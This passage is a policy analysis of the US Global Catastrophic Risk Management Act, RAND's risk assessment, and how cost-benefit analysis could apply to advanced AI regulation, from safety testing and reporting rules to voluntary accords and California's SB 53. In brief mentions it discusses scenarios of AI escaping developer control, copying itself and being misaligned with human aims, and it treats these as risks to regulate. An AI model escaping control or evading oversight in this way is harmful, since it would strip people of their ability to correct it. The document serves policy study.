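The Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator must coordinate the assessment with senior representatives of 16 officials or groups of officials, including the national security adviser, the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State, and the heads of the EPA and NASA. OMB and OIRA, the government's main reviewers of cost-benefit analysis, are not on the list in the U.S. Code, although the Secretary may add others.

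The *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (U.S. Congress, 2022), an earlier Senate version, was introduced "to establish an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk". The final law has no such committee and leaves the work to one department, which has to ask the others for help.

The department's report to Congress must estimate the total risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also analyze the most worrying threats individually, list even very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years. The Act requires estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but it makes no such exception for the total.

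The response strategy covers a wider range of disasters, which the Act calls "catastrophic incidents" and defines as those that cause extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area". A very severe hurricane could qualify. The strategy must explain how the government would provide food, water, shelter, basic communications, health care and public safety. It must be designed for a situation in which several kinds of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments are largely unable to function, and the armed forces are too busy to help much.

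| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the risks | December 23, 2023, then every ten years |
| Response strategy, added to each federal interagency disaster plan | None |
| National exercise to test the strategy | One year after the strategy is added |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise |

The Act has very little on prevention. The report on the risks may recommend new laws, but only laws that would support further assessment. The department must separately recommend ways to improve readiness and response. The department could carry out all these duties without proposing anything that would make a nuclear war or a pandemic less likely. The Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

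### How RAND assessed the risks

The department's science directorate and FEMA gave the assessment to a research center that RAND operates for the department. The center produced *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). Pielke dates its publication to about the end of October 2024, ten months after the report to Congress was due. RAND wrote it to inform the government's response to the Act, and its findings are not necessarily the department's official views.

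The team reviewed unclassified research on six hazards. The Act names five of them: asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics, and supervolcanoes. The sixth, artificial intelligence, falls under the Act's broader category of threats from emerging technologies. For each hazard, the team examined how a catastrophe could happen, what the consequences would be, how good the evidence was, and how the risk might change over the next decade.

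The researchers judged consequences in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They sorted deaths only by order of magnitude, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". They wanted to include disasters that kill relatively few people but destroy a society's ability to govern itself. A calculation based on the value of a statistical life would largely leave out that kind of harm.

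The assessment did not make probability the main basis for comparing hazards. The evidence for several hazards was too thin, and the assessment questioned whether surveys of experts could make up for this. It also argued that the six hazards arise from such different processes that comparing them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". But the government still has to divide its money among these hazards, and Phillips-Robins would say that any division implies a view of how likely each hazard is.

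Willis and colleagues were most confident that extinction would be permanent and that people can recover from lesser disasters. They had medium confidence about how societies recover from catastrophes, because history offers some examples. They had low confidence about how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilization or to extinction. By this they meant that current understanding could easily change, not that these outcomes were unlikely.

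### What the assessment found

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | At most about 1 in 15,000 a year | Clear that such eruptions occur, weaker on global effects | Constant |
| Asteroid causing global devastation | About 1 in 10 million a year | Geological record and telescope observations | Constant or falling |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
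| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory leaks or engineered pathogens | Rising |
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Rising, by an unknown amount |

The first two hazards are the only ones for which Willis and colleagues thought the evidence was good enough to call a global catastrophe very unlikely. Over the Act's 30-year period, the table's figures imply a probability of at most about 1 in 500 for a supervolcano and 1 in 330,000 for a large asteroid. The summary of findings gives no combined estimate for all six hazards, although the Act requires the department to provide one.

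The team thought the danger of pandemics was growing mainly because of human behavior. People travel more, move into wild habitats, and work with dangerous pathogens in a growing number of laboratories. The team cites a data set of 71 incidents of laboratory-related exposure or infection between 1975 and 2016. Such records show that accidents happen, but not how likely one is to start a pandemic. Better vaccines and treatments could offset some of the added danger.

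The researchers treated AI mainly as something that could worsen other dangers. For example, a faulty warning system might lead a president to order a nuclear strike, or AI tools might help someone design a pathogen. As a record of expert opinion, they cited surveys of AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, at 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. They found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humans within 30 years, and called such scenarios "thought exercises".

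The assessment makes general recommendations that governments use comprehensive risk assessments, fund more research, cooperate internationally, make plans where the evidence is adequate, and adapt their planning where uncertainty cannot be removed. It also lists possible measures for each hazard, such as deflecting asteroids, reducing nuclear arsenals, developing vaccines faster, and pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. It does not estimate how much each measure would cost or reduce the risk.

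### From a risk assessment to a cost-benefit analysis

A risk assessment describes a danger, while a cost-benefit analysis compares possible responses to it. The largest danger is not always the best place to spend money. According to the table, a supervolcanic eruption is more than 600 times as likely as a large asteroid impact. But Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent an eruption, whereas NASA has already changed an asteroid's orbit, so money spent on asteroids could do more good.

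The assessment includes the idea of "net risk", the risk that remains after allowing for a hazard's benefits and for protective measures. According to the assessment, the dangers of AI should be weighed against its benefits, but it quantifies neither, so an official could not use net risk to choose between policies.

Suppose NASA proposed a program to find more asteroids about 300 meters across and keep a spacecraft ready to deflect one. Although asteroids are among the best understood of the six hazards, the assessment supplies only one of the numbers needed for a cost-benefit analysis of the program. Another is the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, and the rest of the figures here are invented.

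| Number needed | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that such an asteroid hits the Earth | 1 in 100,000 | RAND's assessment |
| Share of the danger from asteroids not yet found | 50% | Invented |
| Average deaths if one hits | 10 million | Invented |
| Chance that the program finds and deflects it | 50% | Invented |
| Value of preventing one death | $14.2 million | Department of Transportation |
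| Yearly cost of the program | $100 million | Invented |

The second row matters because astronomers can rule out a collision with most asteroids once they know their orbits, so the long-run frequency overstates the remaining danger. On these figures, undiscovered asteroids would kill an average of 50 people a year, and the program would prevent half of those deaths. Saving 25 lives a year is worth $355 million, so the program would pass a cost-benefit test with net benefits of $255 million a year. It would break even with about a 14% chance of success.

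That result counts deaths worldwide. Only about one of the 25 lives saved each year would be American, a benefit of $14.2 million, so an agency that counted only Americans would reject the program.

A full analysis would need more still:

- damage to property, farmland and the climate
- the cost and success rate of alternatives, such as more telescopes without a spacecraft, or better evacuation plans
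- the years in which the costs and benefits arise, and the discount rate
- any new risks, such as the diplomatic effects of developing nuclear devices for use in space

The scientists who advised NASA in 2003 on its asteroid search estimated many of these numbers for different telescopes. An analyst studying engineered pandemics would find this harder, because RAND's assessment found little evidence even for the first row of the table.

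### The strategy and exercises after 2024

It is unclear whether the department has finished the response strategy or held the exercise to test it. The Act does not require the department to make either one public. Because the strategy has no deadline, the exercise and the report that follows it have no fixed dates either. The department could postpone all three indefinitely without missing a deadline.

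The exercise would belong to the National Exercise Program, a four-year cycle of drills. FEMA runs the program through its National Exercise Division, and a committee of the National Security Council sets the priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* describes a 2018 drill based on a Mid-Atlantic hurricane and a 2022 drill based on a Pacific Northwest earthquake. An exercise based on the Act's assumptions would be much harsher, since help might not arrive from other states or the military. FEMA canceled most of the 2020 exercise, on cybersecurity, because its staff were needed for the Covid-19 response.

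In 2025, the Trump administration dismantled the Agency for International Development, one of the agencies that the department must consult. It had been one of the government's main sources of expertise on disasters abroad.

The next report to Congress on the risks is not due until December 2033. That interval is far too long for AI, though it may suit supervolcanoes. In September 2026, less than two years after the assessment appeared, RAND published a study of American strategy for artificial superintelligence. In the summary on its *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* page, RAND wrote that "a growing number of experts believe superintelligence is possible". The department could update its assessment sooner, but the Act does not require it to.

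### How far the law meets the demand for a proactive process

The Act is more durable than the two proposed executive orders would be, because only Congress can repeal it. It also names the officials responsible. Unlike Livermore's draft order, it requires them to consider dangers that no single agency covers, including those from new technologies.

The Act's requirements fall well short of those of the Catastrophic Risk Review. It does not require a search for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, and no agency has to respond to the assessment. The health department, for example, could learn from the assessment that engineered pandemics were a growing danger and change nothing. The long interval between reports also makes it easy for officials to treat the work as finished.

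The assessment provides some evidence on whether procedure or method is the greater barrier. Congress ordered the work, the department paid for it, and a large research team did it but could not produce a reliable probability for most of the hazards. A new procedure evidently does not remove that difficulty. But RAND did not test Livermore's claim that many measures would pass a cost-benefit test even without reliable probabilities.

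Congress could bring the law closer to his proposal with a short amendment requiring each report to identify the most promising measures against each hazard, with their costs and a range of estimates for how much they would reduce the risk. If no one could estimate the reduction, the report could give the break-even figure instead. Adding OIRA to the list of offices consulted would bring in people who review such calculations as part of their job.

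## Applying cost-benefit analysis to advanced AI

RAND's researchers found little data on the dangers of advanced AI, and Livermore found no agency clearly in charge of them. AI therefore raises the problems of both method and procedure, which makes it a hard test of Livermore's claim that procedure is the main barrier.

### What an analysis would have to contain

Imagine a federal rule that required developers to submit their most capable models to independent safety tests before releasing them. The agency would need four estimates:

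- the chance of a catastrophe without the rule
- how far the rule would lower that chance
- what developers would spend to comply
- what the public would lose if useful models arrived later or not at all

Published estimates of the baseline risk vary widely, partly because they describe different events. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. That phrase could cover disasters that most people survive. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz report that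 many computer scientists think such warnings are overinflated. An analyst would also have to convert any of these figures into a yearly probability.

Nobody has measured how much safety testing would reduce the risk, but an agency could estimate it in steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of the risk comes from models the rule covers, the tests would detect a dangerous model 30% of the time, and developers would fix half the problems detected. The rule would then remove 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5%, of the risk. Critics could dispute each figure separately. The agency would also have to subtract any risk the rule added, for example by moving development to countries with weaker safeguards.

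Compliance costs are the easiest of the four to estimate, because developers know what testing costs them. Delays could cost far more. If a model would help doctors save lives, a rule that holds it back for a month means that some patients die who would have been saved.

### A break-even example

In this hypothetical example, the testing rule costs developers $2 billion a year and delays each year's new models by one month. Those models would bring Americans an additional $120 billion a year in benefits, so the delay costs another $10 billion. The rule must therefore prevent at least $12 billion of expected harm a year to justify its costs. The table includes only American deaths, valued at the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million each.

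| Catastrophe the rule might prevent | Value of the lives lost | Yearly reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million Americans die | $14.2 trillion | 1 in 1,200 |
| A tenth of Americans die | $469 trillion | 1 in 39,000 |
| All Americans die | $4.7 quadrillion | 1 in 390,000 |

If the rule removed 13.5% of the risk, it would break even at a yearly chance of human extinction of about 1 in 53,000. The survey's lower median of 5%, spread over a century, is about 1 in 2,000 a year, so a regulator who accepted it would easily approve the rule. A regulator who put the yearly risk at 1 in a million would reject the rule even if it removed all of the risk.

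The result is much more sensitive to delay. Suppose that each year's models would also prevent 20,000 American deaths a year, and that the rule delayed them by a year instead of a month. The yearly cost would rise to about $406 billion, and the same 13.5% reduction would justify that cost only if the chance of extinction were at least 1 in 1,600 a year, or about 0.6% over a decade. Experts disagree about whether the risk is that high.

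### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones asks how much of its income a society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In his model, a typical person chooses spending x to maximize:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here y is income, u is the benefit from consuming what is left, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after the spending, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it to the present. With income set at 1, the risk is:

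δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)ᵀˣ]

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by one year's entire GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

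Jones gives no weight to future generations in the baseline. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk reduces the optimal share to 8.3%, and doubling it raises the share to 23.2%. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the optimal share would be 5.9%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different parameter values. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or the spending reduced it too little.

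He compares these amounts with the nearly 4% of GDP that Americans gave up in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount for AI is at least 1% of GDP (over $310 billion a year).

#### A problem with the years

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own figures. He calculates that removing all of the avoidable risk, which is half of the total, would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year over ten years. Yet optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would remove only two thirds of the avoidable risk.

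The discrepancy appears to arise because the model compares the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten. In the model's equations, counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The recommendation of 15.8% would then apply to a 10% risk of extinction, and that of 8.3% to a 5% risk. At Jones's 1% baseline, the best amount to spend would then be zero.

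His conclusion that governments should spend heavily therefore still holds for anyone who accepts the survey's medians and his other assumptions, but if the risk is put at 1%, it depends on how much each dollar reduces that risk. Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would reduce it by only a quarter of a percentage point. If the same money removed seven eighths of the avoidable risk instead of half, some spending would pay for itself even at 1%. Shulman and Thornley assume that their package, which covers other catastrophes as well, reduces risk about 30 times as much per dollar as Jones assumes. Neither paper has much evidence for its figure.

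#### Replies to Jones

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest much more but doubts that a value of life derived from small individual risks shows what society would pay to prevent extinction. She compares AI with asteroids. By her rough estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion to cut the ten-year chance of losing its population to an asteroid by 1 in 83,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model.

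This comparison shows how little the government has spent, not how much Americans value their lives. Chevalier notes that only 9% of adults in a 2023 survey opposed asteroid defense by NASA. She suggests that people may find small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the spending to others because everyone benefits from it. With AI, a country could also gain by continuing development while its rivals slowed down.

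In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists biases that could distort the survey of AI researchers, including the framing of its questions. He also doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposed safeguards affect both. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's does not examine the incentives of a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with human aims, and assumes it would harm people.

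Jones's model leaves out the cost of slower progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure it by imagining a company that divides its computing power among building more capable models, safety research, and serving customers. At full speed, the company's models would surpass top human experts in 18 months. If customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period, and the company put that computing power into safety research, with relatively more of it in the early months, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk.

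Gan describes these results as a conditional scenario, not a forecast. They are most useful for showing that the loss from devoting computing power to safety depends on where that computing power comes from. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now but doesn't delay any model. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point at which the company can shift its research capacity to serving customers. An agency that required a minimum share of computing power for safety would have to estimate both kinds of loss.

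### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

Insurers usually estimate losses from records of similar events, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. They had the same difficulty with terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares the largest losses with private insurers. The Treasury Department also runs an annual "data call", in which it describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what it would cost them.

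In August 2026, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors proposed adapting the Treasury's terrorism exercise to AI. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes the exercise's 2026 scenario, in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and how long the cloud service takes to recover. Insurers then estimate the total losses and how much they and the government would each pay. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

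All but the smallest relevant insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and his co-authors think a version for AI would train people to analyze unfamiliar dangers and would reveal precautions that governments could take immediately. They expect the discipline of underwriting to discourage exaggerated scenarios. An earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), warns against inferring future risks only from past experience and recommends generating catastrophic scenarios systematically.

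The exercise would estimate the size of the loss but not its probability, and a cost-benefit analysis needs both. With a loss estimate, an agency could at least calculate a break-even point. If an AI disaster would cost $240 billion, the testing rule would have to lower its yearly chance by 5 percentage points to justify the rule's cost of $12 billion a year. The agency would also need to adjust insurers' estimates, because an insurance claim for a death can be far smaller than the value of a statistical life.

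The proposal concedes that AI catastrophes could be far larger than terrorist attacks and could set off further disasters. Insurers are already reluctant to cover AI. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that an insurance standards organization has released a template excluding damage by generative AI from a wide range of claims. The reinsurer Munich Re limits its policy for AI model errors to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Anthropic's filing for its planned share offering, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident.

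A data call would not require insurers to sell coverage, so a shortage of capital is no reason to reject it. Insurers' limited expertise is a more serious objection. They could probably estimate the cost of an AI-assisted cyberattack, which resembles events they already study, but they have no special knowledge of how people might lose control of an AI system.

### Cost-benefit analysis as a restraint

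Opponents of AI regulation also appeal to cost-benefit analysis. CircleID's *The Case Against Regulating AI in One Chart* argues that AI policy should follow Clinton's Executive Order 12866 instead of Europe's precautionary principle. It points out that $100 invested in large American companies in 1994 had grown to $2,643, while the same investment in Germany had grown to $1,021. This is weak evidence, since share prices depend on many things besides regulatory review.

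Jones himself made a better argument in a 2024 paper on what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. He found that they could reasonably accept quite large risks if AI also reduced mortality, because more people would then die if AI were delayed. Without large gains in life expectancy, accepting the risk makes sense only if η, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value, is close to 1.

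Speed might also make people safer. Gan cites work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological development can lower total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous. Society may also learn about a technology's dangers by using it, and the economist Joshua Gans finds that this learning generally favors faster adoption.

The Trump administration has made a similar view its policy. Its 2025 AI Action Plan aims to keep government from slowing AI innovation, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. Trump and his supporters also argue that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it.

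An agency could count each of these arguments as a cost of delay or as a risk the rule would increase. They are good reasons to reject a rule that holds back useful models for years while adding little safety. They are much weaker against rules that delay nothing, such as a requirement to report on models already in development.

### The 2024 reporting rule

The federal government came closest to such a requirement in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring AI developers to report to it every quarter. The bureau relied on a Biden executive order and the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would have covered very large computing clusters and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

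*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to report their plans for the next six months and then answer more detailed questions within 30 days. The subjects included cybersecurity, the ownership of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons or could copy itself. The Bureau justified the rule mainly on national defense grounds.

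The reports would probably have cost little. If 15 companies had each spent 500 hours a year on them at $150 an hour, the total would have been about $1.1 million a year. The benefits are harder to value, because the reports would improve safety only if someone acted on them. If they had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leading officials to adopt a measure with net benefits of $12 billion, their expected value would be $12 million a year, about ten times their cost.

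The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research group, objected that the rule would miss capable models trained with less computing power. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) also warned that the rule would burden open-source projects, which often have no single owner who could report. Both objections are more about whom the rule should cover than whether the government should collect the information. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule.

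### The voluntary accord

The Trump administration has since relied on voluntary measures. In May 2026 it canceled the signing of an order that would have let developers share models with the government up to 90 days before release. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) attributes the reversal to objections from Silicon Valley, even though the order included no penalties, licenses or preapproval. Trump signed an order on voluntary reviews in June, but the government kept the resulting framework private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

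On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and assign an independent board committee to oversee the work.

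According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no regulatory requirements.

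Nobody had to analyze the accord's costs and benefits. Executive Order 12866 defines a regulation as an agency statement that the agency intends to have the force of law. The accord is a set of promises by companies, so OIRA had nothing to review. No agency had to compare it with stricter or cheaper alternatives, invite public comment, or defend its reasoning in court. The administration also avoided its own requirement to repeal ten regulations for each new one.

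Voluntary measures can still be worthwhile, and companies can adopt them much faster than an agency can write a rule. But they complicate any later analysis. The signatories say it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. An agency that did so could count only the benefits the rule added. If the companies had already achieved 70% of the possible reduction in risk, the agency could count the remaining 30%, plus any effect on companies that had not signed. It would need to know how well the voluntary controls worked, but the accord does not require companies to publish that information.

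### California's threshold

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

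| Source of the threshold | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Scholar cited by Phillips-Robins | Ten million deaths would qualify, ten thousand would not |
| Phillips-Robins | At least tens of millions of deaths |
| Shulman and Thornley | 5 billion deaths |

The highest of these thresholds is 100 million times California's. At $14.2 million per life, 50 deaths count as a loss of $710 million, so the Act's thresholds for deaths and property damage are roughly comparable. To justify its cost, a $12 billion testing rule would have to prevent about 17 such incidents a year or lower the yearly chance of human extinction by 1 in 390,000. A lawmaker who used an extinction estimate to defend a rule against "catastrophic risk" in California's sense would greatly exaggerate the rule's benefits.

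The low threshold makes more sense for disclosure, because a state that demanded information only after ten million deaths would get it too late. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and sooner if lives are in immediate danger. Over the years, these reports could give analysts a record of smaller failures, but not a reliable estimate of the probability of human extinction.

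The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) overstates the problem when it complains that no government body can do anything about the incidents companies report. The state attorney general can seek fines from developers who break the law, but the Act gives nobody the power to shut down a dangerous model.

### Which constraint is tighter

For inexpensive measures, the missing procedure is the bigger obstacle. Mandatory reporting and short safety tests could pass a cost-benefit analysis at probabilities far below the survey's median estimates. An official could still reject them by arguing that the danger is extremely remote or that the safety tests would not work, but agencies are not currently required to make that argument.

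The missing estimates matter more for a long pause in AI development. The costs could reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the result of the analysis would depend on the baseline risk, the benefits lost, and above all how much the pause would reduce the risk. A new procedure could improve some of these estimates. Quarterly reports would show what companies are building and a data call would produce estimates of losses, but neither could determine the chance of an unprecedented loss of control.

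The government has not required even the inexpensive measures, so procedure is the more immediate problem for AI. But a president also has to want the analysis. When asked in September 2026 whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, Trump said, "No, I don't have any."

He has nevertheless created a body that could do some of the work. In October 2026 he announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force. It is to consult companies and public interest groups and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its composition and deadline resemble those of Livermore's working group. To serve the same purpose, it would also have to compare specific safety measures and estimate their costs and benefits.
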